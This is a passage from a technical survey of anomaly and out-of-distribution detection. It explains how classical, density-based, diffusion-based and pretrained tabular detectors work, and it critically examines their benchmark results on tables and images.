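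Isolation forest makes every cut within the range of the training data, so a new value of 900 follows the same path as 9 and gets the same score. It also has trouble with rows whose values are unusual only in combination. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg may each be ordinary in a table of adults, but together they are rare, and isolation forest needs many cuts to single them out because each cut uses only one column. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic tables. When the anomalies broke the usual dependence between columns, isolation forest had a mean AUROC of 0.677 and nearest neighbours had 0.849. When they came from measurement errors, which tend to produce extreme values, the figures were 0.947 and 0.965.

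ECOD scores each column separately and ignores combinations of values. For each column, it computes the share of training values at or below the new value (the left tail) and the share at or above it (the right tail). It takes the negative logarithm of each share, then sums the left-tail results across columns and does the same for the right-tail results. A third sum uses only the longer tail of each column, judged by the column's skewness. The score is the largest of the three sums. ECOD has no hyperparameters to tune, and users can see which column caused a flag.

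ECOD misses values that fall in a gap in the middle of a column. In the example, three training values lie below 2.0 and three above, so the new point at 2.0 gets the lowest possible score.

### One-class SVM and Deep SVDD

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training data. It usually measures the similarity between two inputs with a Gaussian kernel, $K(a,b) = e^{-\gamma \lVert a-b\rVert^2}$. Fitting gives each training example a weight $\alpha_i$, which is zero for most examples well inside the boundary, and an offset $\rho$. The score is

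$$s(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x)$$

and inputs with a positive score lie outside the boundary. The hyperparameter $\nu$ caps the share of training examples that may fall outside, so $\nu = 0.05$ allows at most 5%.

Results depend heavily on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the similarity between 2.0 and 1.2 is 0.53, so the new point still resembles the cluster. With $\gamma = 100$, the similarity is almost zero. A small $\gamma$ gives a loose boundary that can include anomalies between clusters. A large $\gamma$ fits the boundary tightly around individual training examples, so the detector flags ordinary new inputs.

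Deep SVDD (support vector data description) replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network $\phi$. The engineer chooses a centre $c$, usually the average output of the network before this training begins, and then trains the weights $W$ to bring all normal examples close to it:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi_W(x_i) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The score is the squared distance from $\phi_W(x)$ to $c$. The main hyperparameters are the network's design, the size of its output, the penalty $\lambda$ and the length of training.

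A network that collapses to outputting the centre $c$ for every input would have a data loss of zero and detect nothing. Standard versions leave out the network's bias terms to make this collapse harder. The network can still collapse partially, because ignoring anything that varies among normal inputs lowers the loss. It will then map anomalies that differ only in those respects close to $c$.

### Autoencoders

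In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses the input into a short vector, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the input from that vector. The engineer trains both on normal data to minimise the squared difference between input and output, which is also the score for new inputs. The length of the vector is the most important hyperparameter. If the vector is too short, the autoencoder rebuilds normal inputs badly, and if it is too long, the autoencoder can copy almost anything, including anomalies.

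Reconstruction error can be low for inputs far from the training data. Suppose the training points are $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, and a linear autoencoder compresses each to its position along the diagonal. It reconstructs $(2,3)$ as $(2.5, 2.5)$, with a squared error of 0.5. It reconstructs $(10,10)$ perfectly, so that point gets a score of zero even though it is much farther from the training data. Nonlinear autoencoders can behave similarly. Blank or blurred images are a particular risk because they contain little detail to reconstruct, while an ordinary image with fine texture may have a large error.

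### Why density models can prefer strange images

A density model estimates $p(x)$, the probability density of the training data, and the natural score is $-\log p(x)$. One common design, the normalising flow, turns an input into a vector of the same length through an invertible function $f$, and computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log density of the transformed vector under a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The second accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

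Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood can fail badly as a detection score, although researchers had long expected it to work once the models were good enough. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of new images in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The result was 3.46 bits for CIFAR-10 test images, 2.39 for photographs of house numbers and 0.59 for plain single-colour images. Over the 3,072 pixel values in each image, the gap between the first two makes the typical density of a house number about $2^{3300}$ times higher than that of a CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to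 CIFAR-10.

#### The explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the two datasets have similar average pixel values but that house numbers vary less around them. A one-dimensional example shows how this smaller variation can make likelihood a poor OOD score. Suppose ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The OOD values lie near the peak of the ID density, so $-\log p(x)$ has an AUROC of only 0.06, even with the exact ID density.

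*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) analyses the failure in terms of entropy, $H$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, write the difference in average log-likelihood between ID data $P$ and OOD data $Q$ under a model $p$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = D(Q\,\|\,p) - D(P\,\|\,p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

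where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch. In the example, $D(Q\,\|\,p)$ is 1.81, $D(P\,\|\,p)$ is zero and the entropy difference is −2.30. The total is −0.49, so OOD data get the higher average likelihood.

**Typical sets.** In many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost no data. Samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions nearly all lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the mean, though the density at the mean is far higher. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their test statistic is

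$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p$ on the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out normal data. The test is most useful for batches, but a batch in deployment usually mixes ID and OOD inputs. It also cannot separate datasets whose likelihoods have the same distribution.

**Image complexity.** In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues found that generative models assign high likelihoods to simple images, whatever the images show. When the researchers gradually smoothed random noise into a single colour, its likelihood rose at each step. Across datasets, likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the compressed image file.

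**Model bias.** Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied how flows assign likelihood. Each layer predicts some pixels from others, and the likelihood is high when those predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any image, so a flow trained on clothing could also predict the pixels of handwritten digits. The same flows could tell two datasets apart when the team explicitly trained them to, so they had the capacity to do it, but ordinary training did not produce that ability.

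These explanations are mostly compatible. Typical sets explain how a model can give high density to images it would almost never generate, and model bias explains why house numbers are among those images. But typical sets probably don't explain all of the failure. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs hardly overlap, so some of it must come from errors in the estimated density, as Zhang and colleagues argue. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple case in which a badly chosen model peaks at a value that is very rare in the data, as a single bell curve does when fitted to two separate clusters.

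#### The fixes

Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size of the image, $L(x)$, from the model's score, with both in bits per dimension:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose an ordinary photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5 bits as a compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 bits and 3 bits. Subtracting the compressed size gives scores of −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number now looks stranger. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this correction raised AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736, but this probably overstates the detector's performance. The test compared CIFAR-100 with the model's own training images, and even new CIFAR-10 images tended to score as stranger than those, with an AUROC of 0.618. With a different generative model, AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

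Another fix divides the likelihood by the likelihood from a second model, trained on altered images to capture only background patterns. Kirichenko and colleagues got better detection by training flows on high-level features from a pretrained network instead of on pixels.

Kim and Yoon add noise to each image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images whose pretrained features are less similar to those of the training set. This corrects the ranking because noise lowers the likelihood. They also found that the method works about as well when the flow receives only the noise. In that case, all the information about the image comes from the feature similarity, and it is unclear what an operator gains by using the flow instead of a nearest-neighbour score on the same features.

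A more basic objection is that density is the wrong quantity. Li and colleagues note that the chance of an input being OOD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, which $p(x)$ alone does not determine. Density also depends on how the data are recorded, so storing pixel values on a logarithmic scale can change which of two images has the higher density. In one of their examples, ID data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the correct ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero gives 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger values and the OOD values tend to be larger. An operator therefore can't choose a density model for detection by how well it fits normal data.

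The reversal seems to be much less common in tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalising flow on 47 tabular datasets and found it competitive with 13 other detectors. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between columns. However, their definition of failure is lenient, because it requires most other detectors to beat the flow and every one that does to win by a clear margin. On one dataset the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but this did not count as a failure because the narrowest lead over it was 0.0002. Many of the other detectors also did worse than guessing on that dataset, so it may simply be hard.

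### Diffusion-based detectors

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To use one as a detector, the operator adds noise to an input image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A model trained on normal images should restore them more accurately than it restores other images.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the normal values are −1 and 1, equally often, and an OOD value is 0. After heavy noise is added, the two normal values can't be told apart, so the model's best estimate of the original value is close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for normal inputs and about 0 for the OOD input.

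In this example, a small change to a noisy input near 0 moves the model's guess a long way towards −1 or 1. DUO uses this sensitivity as a second score. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the activations in one layer of the model respond, and adds up the strength of the response along its three main directions. It then standardises the reconstruction error and the sensitivity using normal calibration data and takes a weighted average of the two.

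Javid and colleagues compared detectors on 12 pairs made from four datasets of small images, without tuning DUO on OOD data. The times are for processing one image at a time on a data-centre GPU.

| Detector | What it measures | Mean AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | Estimated density | 0.584 | Not reported |
| LMD | Error in filling in deleted parts of the image | 0.771 | 190.85 |
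| GEPC | Consistency of the model's response to transformed images | 0.784 | 0.15 |
| DiffPath | Shape of the path from image to noise | 0.784 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | Reconstruction error at several noise levels | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | Uncertainty in the denoised image | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | Reconstruction error and sensitivity | 0.897 | 0.28 |

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that diffusion likelihoods, like older ones, depend strongly on image complexity, and proposed a ratio corrected for complexity. The newer scores are much better on average but still vary widely between datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID, DUO had an AUROC of 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.544 on photographs of faces, where DiffPath reached 0.887. With house numbers as ID, however, DiffPath fell to 0.328 on faces. On tabular data, a diffusion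 detector ranked below plain nearest neighbours in the comparison by Ding and colleagues.

The hospital would first have to train a diffusion model on its own cell images. At 0.28 seconds per cell, scoring 5,000 cells from one slide would take about 23 minutes, though processing images in batches should reduce this. DUO chooses which layer to read by checking how well each one separates normal images from rotated or flipped copies. Unlike faces, cells on a slide have no right way up, so the hospital would need another way to choose the layer.

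### When the training data already contain anomalies

The discussion so far assumes clean training data. Ding et al. and Kim et al. both fitted their detectors to normal examples only, so their results may overstate how well the detectors would work for an operator who has never checked the training set. If 200 of the hospital's 20,000 training images contain unnoticed pen marks, the effect depends on which detector is used.

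LOF has the same problem as the nearest-neighbour score. If the pen marks resemble each other and $k = 50$, all 50 neighbours of a new pen mark may be pen marks already in the training data. Raising $k$ above 200 would solve this but cause more false alarms on rare cell types.

Isolation forest works better because of its subsampling. A subsample of 256 images contains two or three of the pen marks on average, and a few cuts can separate such a small group from the rest. Larger subsamples contain more pen marks, which makes each one harder to isolate.

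ECOD becomes less sensitive to errors that are already in the data. If 200 of a table's 20,000 rows contain an impossible age of 999, the next row with that age has a tail share of about 1%, which adds 4.6 to its score. With clean data, the same age would add about 9.9.

For a one-class SVM, $\nu$ has to be larger than the share of anomalies. A value of 0.03 lets the boundary exclude up to 600 images, which is more than the 200 with pen marks, but it may not exclude all of those 200.

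Autoencoders and Deep SVDD may learn any anomalies in their training data. Squared error makes this worse. If 1% of the training images have pen marks, and each of these starts with 20 times the squared error of an ordinary image, they account for 17% of the loss and so have considerable influence on what an autoencoder learns to reconstruct. Stopping training early can help, because the networks often learn the most common patterns first.

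Cleaning the data is usually worth the effort. The hospital could fit an isolation forest to features of the training images, have someone review the 400 highest-scoring images and remove the faulty ones, then fit the final detector to the rest. A person should decide what to remove, because automatically deleting the top 2% would also remove rare cell types, which the detector would then flag.

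## Benchmark results on tabular data

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point for comparing detectors on tabular data. It tests 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. Fourteen of the algorithms use no labels, seven combine a few labelled anomalies with unlabelled data (semi-supervised), and nine are ordinary classifiers. Forty-seven of the datasets come from earlier collections, in areas such as disease diagnosis and financial fraud. The other ten contain feature vectors that a pretrained network computed from images or text. In each of these, one class is normal and the anomalies are rows sampled from the other classes to make up 5% of the total.

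Han and colleagues trained every detector on 70% of the rows, anomalies included, and kept the default hyperparameters. No label-free detector did significantly better than the rest. Deep SVDD did worse than simpler methods, probably because deep detectors have more hyperparameters and are hard to tune without labels.

Differences were clearer when the team controlled the type of anomaly. They discarded each dataset's real anomalies, fitted a generative model to its normal rows, and produced four kinds of artificial anomaly.

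| Type | How the team generated it | Best label-free detector |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The model of normal rows, with variances five times as large | LOF |
| Global | Random values over slightly more than each column's range | Nearest neighbours |
| Dependency | Ordinary values in each column, but with no relationship between columns | Nearest neighbours |
| Clustered | The model of normal rows, with its means multiplied by five | One-class SVM |

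On the first three types, most methods that used labels did worse than the best label-free detector. Knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can therefore help more than having some labeled examples. However, each test used only one type of anomaly, and real tables often mix several.

Including each anomaly six times in the data reduced the AUROC of label-free detectors by a median of 16%, while the median change for the other detectors was almost zero. Copies in the test set hardly affect AUROC, so the drop must come mainly from copies in the training data.

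### How many labelled anomalies it takes

With 1% of the training anomalies labelled, the semi-supervised methods in ADBench had a median AUROC of 0.76, and most of them beat the best label-free detector. The ordinary classifiers had a median of 0.61, and most needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to beat that detector. The percentages are shares of the anomalies, not of all rows, so 1% could mean fifty labelled examples in one table and one in another.

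Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) varied the number of examples directly in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*. They simulated a factory in which measurements of healthy parts form three clusters and those of faulty parts are scattered around a sphere. They compared 14 detectors on training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 parts, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty. The table gives the range of AUROC across simulations with ten measurements per part and 0.5% faulty parts. XGBOD is a semi-supervised method that combines the scores of label-free detectors with a classifier based on decision trees.

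| Detector | 5 faulty parts | 10 faulty parts | 25 faulty parts | 50 faulty parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.954–0.975 | 0.965–0.975 | 0.968–0.974 | 0.969–0.974 |
| XGBOD | 0.870–0.963 | 0.885–0.971 | 0.947–0.977 | 0.967–0.981 |
| SVM classifier | 0.355–0.922 | 0.514–0.951 | 0.917–0.967 | 0.948–0.975 |

Nearest neighbours and LOF did best when there were fewer than about 20 faulty examples. Methods that learn from faults improved sharply at around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Adding more healthy parts made little difference in most cases.

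The label-free detectors look stronger here than in ADBench partly because Wheat and colleagues removed the faulty parts from the detectors' training data and used the labels to choose hyperparameters. An operator with ten known anomalies may benefit more from using them this way than from training a classifier on them.

The simulation also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many faulty parts. Because Wheat and colleagues knew the exact distributions, they could compute the best possible score, the log of the ratio between the faulty and healthy densities. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both two and ten measurements. At a threshold that flags 1% of healthy parts, however, it missed 7.4% of faulty parts with two measurements and 15% with ten.

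### Detectors trained in advance on synthetic tables

All the detectors described so far have to be fitted to the operator's own table. A newer approach trains one network in advance and applies it to any table without further fitting. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it treats each row of a table roughly as a language model treats a word.

1. Generate a synthetic table with normal rows and labelled anomalies.
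2. Give the network some of the normal rows as context, along with a mixture of other rows whose labels it can't see.
3. Train it to predict which of those other rows are anomalies, and repeat with over a million tables.
4. For a real table, supply normal rows as context and score new rows in a single pass, leaving the weights unchanged.

This training teaches the network to approximate a Bayesian calculation. Let $\phi$ be one of the recipes for generating tables, $D$ the context rows, and $y$ the label of a new row $x$. Then

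$$p(y \mid x, D) \propto \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(D \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

Each recipe counts in proportion to how well it explains the context. Suppose two recipes are equally common, one with normal values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other between 0 and 10. The context values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have a density of 1 under the first recipe and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ under the second. The network should therefore give a new value of 4 a probability of about 0.999 of being an anomaly. If none of the recipes resembles the operator's table, this probability may be badly wrong.

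*FoMo-0D* (Shen, Wen and Akoglu, 2024) introduced the first such detector for tables. Its synthetic normal rows come from mixtures of up to five Gaussian clusters in up to 100 columns. The anomalies come from the same mixtures with some variances multiplied by five, and lie outside the region that holds 90% of the original distribution. Training took about 25 hours on one GPU.

On ADBench, FoMo-0D had an average rank of 11.9 (lower is better) in a comparison with 26 other detectors and some variants. DTE-NP, a diffusion-inspired method that also relies on nearest neighbours, was best at 7.6, and nearest neighbours came second at 9.0. Shen and colleagues stress that FoMo-0D did not differ significantly from nearest neighbours (p = 0.106), but this doesn't show that the two are equally good. DTE-NP was significantly better than FoMo-0D (p = 0.016). On the 42 tables with at most 100 columns,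 the limit used in FoMo-0D's training, no detector was significantly better than FoMo-0D.

FoMo-0D needs no fitting, but it takes 7.7 milliseconds to score a row. On the largest dataset, nearest neighbours took 1.4 seconds to prepare and 0.17 milliseconds to score each row, so it was faster overall for more than about 190 rows.

**TabPFN-OD** is a detector that Ding and colleagues built from TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for ordinary prediction on tables. It predicts each column of a row from the others, with normal rows as context, and scores the row by the average absolute error over the columns. For an adult who is 190 cm tall and weighs 45 kg, TabPFN would probably predict a much higher weight, so the error would be large. The method is slow because it makes a separate prediction for every column, up to a limit of 100.

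### OUTFORMER

Ding and colleagues also built OUTFORMER, a larger successor to FoMo-0D that learns from three sources of synthetic tables:

- **Gaussian mixtures**, with anomalies made much as in FoMo-0D.
- **Structural causal models**, in which some columns influence others through a random network. Anomalies come either from extra noise in one variable, which spreads to the variables it influences, or from a broken or reversed causal link.
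- **Copulas**, which describe the relationship between columns separately from the distribution of each column. One kind of anomaly has values pushed towards the extremes. The other has ordinary values in an unusual combination. For example, a person at the 95th percentile for height and the 93rd for weight might be moved to the 7th percentile for weight.

In a test with a smaller network, simply mixing the three sources lowered average AUROC on ADBench to 0.898, from 0.920 after training on Gaussian mixtures alone. The other two sources dominated the weight updates, so the network learned the Gaussian tables less well.

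The remedy was a curriculum that adjusts itself during training. Ding and colleagues divided the synthetic tables into 25 categories, by type of anomaly and number of columns. A bandit algorithm, which divides trials among options with unknown payoffs, decides how often to draw from each category $c$. The payoff is the variance of the network's losses $\ell_i$ on that category's $n_c$ rows:

$$r(c) = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} (\ell_i - \bar{\ell})^2$$

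If four rows all have a loss of 0.1, the payoff is zero, because the network has nothing left to learn from them. It is also zero if all four have a loss of 3, which suggests the category is still too hard. Losses of 0.1, 0.1, 3 and 3 give a payoff of 2.1, so the network gets more tables of that kind. Training also leaves out the rows with the highest losses, but fewer of them as it goes on. With this curriculum, average AUROC on ADBench rose to 0.926.

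OUTFORMER can take only a limited number of rows and columns at once. For larger tables, it averages 50 scores, each based on a random selection of up to 1,000 context rows and 100 columns. On the largest ADBench tables, averaging raised the average time per table from 1.2 to 12.9 seconds but noticeably improved detection. Tables small enough for a single pass took 0.09 seconds.

### Current results

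Ding and colleagues compared OUTFORMER with 11 other detectors on ADBench and two new collections, OddBench and OvRBench. OddBench has 690 tables whose labels mark real problems such as fraud, failures and defects. OvRBench has 756 tables in which one class is normal and the others supply the anomalies. The table below gives average ranks by AUROC, where 1 is best and 12 is worst. The p-value is the probability that OUTFORMER would lead another detector by at least as much as it did on ADBench if the two were equally good.

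| Detector | ADBench | p-value on ADBench | OddBench | OvRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUTFORMER | 4.02 | – | 4.97 | 5.21 |
| TabPFN-OD | 4.74 | 0.12 | 5.38 | 5.45 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.05 | 0.06 | 5.54 | 5.32 |
| DTE-NP | 5.12 | 0.06 | 4.92 | 5.13 |
| FoMo-0D | 6.00 | 0.01 | 6.24 | 6.67 |
| LOF | 6.04 | Under 0.01 | 6.31 | 6.06 |
| Isolation forest | 8.46 | Under 0.01 | 6.53 | 6.45 |
| Deep SVDD | 9.81 | Under 0.01 | 5.97 | 6.43 |

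On ADBench, OUTFORMER significantly outperforms eight of the 11 other detectors at the 0.05 threshold that Ding and colleagues set, though they write that it significantly outperforms all 11. The three exceptions are its closest competitors. On the new collections, DTE-NP has a very slightly better average rank than OUTFORMER.

OUTFORMER compares more favorably with other detectors on precision-recall area, which depends more on the highest-scoring rows and so matters to an operator who has time to check only those. Its average rank by this measure was 4.73 on OddBench, against 5.23 for DTE-NP, and 4.99 against 5.20 on OvRBench. Over all the tables combined, it was significantly ahead of every other detector.

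Some of OUTFORMER's lead over nearest neighbours may come from how hyperparameters were handled. Ding and colleagues averaged nearest neighbours' results over five values of $k$ from 5 to 100. This gives a fair estimate for an operator who has no basis for choosing $k$, but in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, nearest neighbours ranked better with $k=5$ (an average rank of 9.0) than when averaged over several settings (11.1).

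Ding and colleagues fitted every detector to clean data, so their ADBench results can't be compared with those of Han and colleagues. The new collections are somewhat easier than the data an operator may face, because Ding and colleagues dropped any table on which a classifier trained with labels had an AUROC below 0.60. Operators can't know in advance whether their columns contain that much information about the anomalies.

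Categorical columns are another weak point for OUTFORMER, since none of the synthetic data sources was designed to produce them. On seven tables with many categorical columns, it beat isolation forest on four, tied on one and lost on two. One of the losses was on a large set of online payments with labelled fraud.

### Judging one new table from an average rank

A detector's average rank is a poor predictor of how it will do on any particular dataset. Results can differ widely from that rank, as on the three ADBench datasets below, which contain fetal heart rate measurements (cardiotocography) and satellite readings of land (landsat) and diseased trees (wilt). GOAD, a deep detector, ranked second to last on ADBench overall.

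| Detector | Average rank on ADBench | AUROC, cardiotocography | AUROC, landsat | AUROC, wilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUTFORMER | 4.02 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| TabPFN-OD | 4.74 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.05 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| FoMo-0D | 6.00 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Isolation forest | 8.46 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GOAD | 9.32 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

GOAD had the highest AUROC of all 12 detectors on cardiotocography, and OUTFORMER was close to guessing on landsat.

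Ranks also don't show how much detectors differ in performance. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.91 on nine tables and 0.50 on a tenth, while detector B has 0.90 on all ten. A has the better average rank, 1.1 against 1.9, but B is the safer choice for an untested table.

On ADBench, OUTFORMER beat nearest neighbours on 49% of the tables, lost on 32% and tied on the rest. If a new table were like a random draw from ADBench, nearest neighbours would do better about one time in three. On OvRBench, OUTFORMER won on 42% of the tables and lost on 45%. A pretrained detector like OUTFORMER saves the operator from choosing hyperparameters, but these results don't justify using it without comparing it with nearest neighbours.

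The hospital could treat the 1,024 features of its cell images as a table. Each of OUTFORMER's 50 passes would then use about a tenth of the columns. The closest comparison in ADBench is a table of 512 features computed from CIFAR-10 photographs. OUTFORMER had an AUROC of 0.71 on that table, compared with 0.70 for LOF and 0.68 for nearest neighbours, so switching to OUTFORMER probably wouldn't give the hospital a large gain.

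## Benchmark results on images

Image datasets seldom come with labelled anomalies, so researchers build OOD benchmarks by combining datasets:

1. Choose a labelled collection of images as ID data, train a classifier on it and freeze the weights.
2. Choose several other collections whose classes are absent from the first. These are the OOD sets.
3. Pass the ID test images and each OOD set through the frozen classifier, and compute every detector's score.
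4. Calculate AUROC and FPR95 separately for each OOD set.

All the post-hoc detectors use the same features and logits, so differences in their results come from the scores and their settings.

### OpenOOD

Early papers used different OOD sets, and some researchers tuned their detectors on the test images. OpenOOD, a shared benchmark and code library from 2022, was designed to make results comparable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to larger datasets and 40 methods. It uses four ID sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet that needs less compute. Gutbrod and colleagues followed the same plan in their medical benchmarks.

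The near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 contain similar kinds of objects, while the far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide OOD sets this way, so Zhang and colleagues classed a set as near if detectors did badly on it. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore low partly because the sets were selected for low scores.

The library tunes hyperparameters on OOD images whose classes don't appear in the test sets, and the outliers for methods such as outlier exposure also come from classes outside the test sets. In the first version, these outliers shared classes with the test sets, so the methods had in effect trained on the test categories. A second, "full-spectrum" setting adds corrupted, stylised and newly collected ImageNet photographs to the in-distribution images, and all the methods had difficulty with it.

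The table gives the AUROC of some post-hoc scores in the standard setting. The classifier is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.90 |
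| ViM | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.72 / 0.93 |
| ReAct | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| GradNorm | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.90 |

No detector was best on every benchmark. ASH had the highest scores on ImageNet but did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on near OOD for ImageNet. Network size doesn't seem to explain this, because ASH also had the best far-OOD score of the post-hoc methods on the 200-class set, where the classifier was a ResNet-18.

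Since MSP, the 2016 baseline, detectors have improved mostly on far OOD. On ImageNet, the best post-hoc score improved on MSP by 10 points for far OOD but only 2 points for near OOD. Outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100, which has small images, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 on the 200-class set, where it also slightly lowered the far-OOD score.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate detectors such as Mahalanobis++ and NegLabel. In November 2025, version 1.5 was still the newest release on OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), and the latest news item there was from June 2023.

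### Known objects in the OOD sets

An image benchmark's OOD set can also include images of known classes by mistake. Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD set show known classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, a perfect detector correctly accepts about 95% of these mislabeled images, so its measured FPR95 is about 19% instead of zero. A worse detector that flags known objects in unfamiliar settings might get a better score.

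*In or Out?* looked for such errors in 400 images from each of 11 popular OOD sets for ImageNet. Removing every image that contained an ImageNet object left 2,715 of the 4,400, including only 153 of the 400 from a set of scene photographs. The paper also introduced NINCO ("no ImageNet class objects"), a new OOD set of 5,879 hand-selected images.

In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the effect of this cleaning using EVA02-L, a much stronger classifier than ResNet-50. Mean FPR95 over the 11 sets fell from 22.6% on all the images to 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On one set of plant and animal species, it fell from 40% to 15%. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because these figures are for the best of 21 detectors on each set, and a lucky result is more likely on a small sample. The smallest cleaned sample had 151 images, and its best FPR95 of 7.3% corresponds to 11 wrongly accepted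 images.

Contamination also affects OpenOOD's ImageNet results. SSB-hard, one of its two near-OOD sets, is among the 11, and only 208 of the 400 images sampled from it passed the check.

EVA02-L did fairly well on sets that researchers had checked by hand. Its best FPR95 was 17% on NINCO and 19% on ImageNet-OOD (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky), compared with 59% and 64% for a ResNet-50. But the improvement may come partly from earlier exposure to the "new" classes, because EVA02-L had trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied ImageNet-OOD's images.

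### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Even a clean OOD set may differ from the ID data in style or image quality, which gives detectors an extra signal. To reduce such differences, Rozumnyi and colleagues took the OOD images for their benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k (September 2026), from ImageNet itself. The benchmark, which includes the near-OOD photographs on which they tested image-text models, consists of mislabelled validation images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. One image labelled "French horn" shows a concert tuba, and one labelled "wool" shows a cloudy sky.

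An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these independently, using:

- a description from the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original label
- the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the image
- a list of known classes that people often confuse with the original one.

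If the two annotators agreed, their verdict was final. If not, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as OOD only if all three agreed.

This process produced 655 OOD images from 522 classes. Another 962 images contained a known class, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980. ReImageNet had marked 474 images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but 197 of these contained one. Labels checked only once are therefore not reliable enough for this kind of test.

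No detector did well on the 655 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers with 21 post-hoc scores each. The lowest FPR95 among these was 64.4%, from DINOv3 (6.7 billion parameters) with a version of relative Mahalanobis distance that normalises the features. The best image-text model had an FPR95 of 51%, the lowest for any combination that did not use the true names of the OOD classes.

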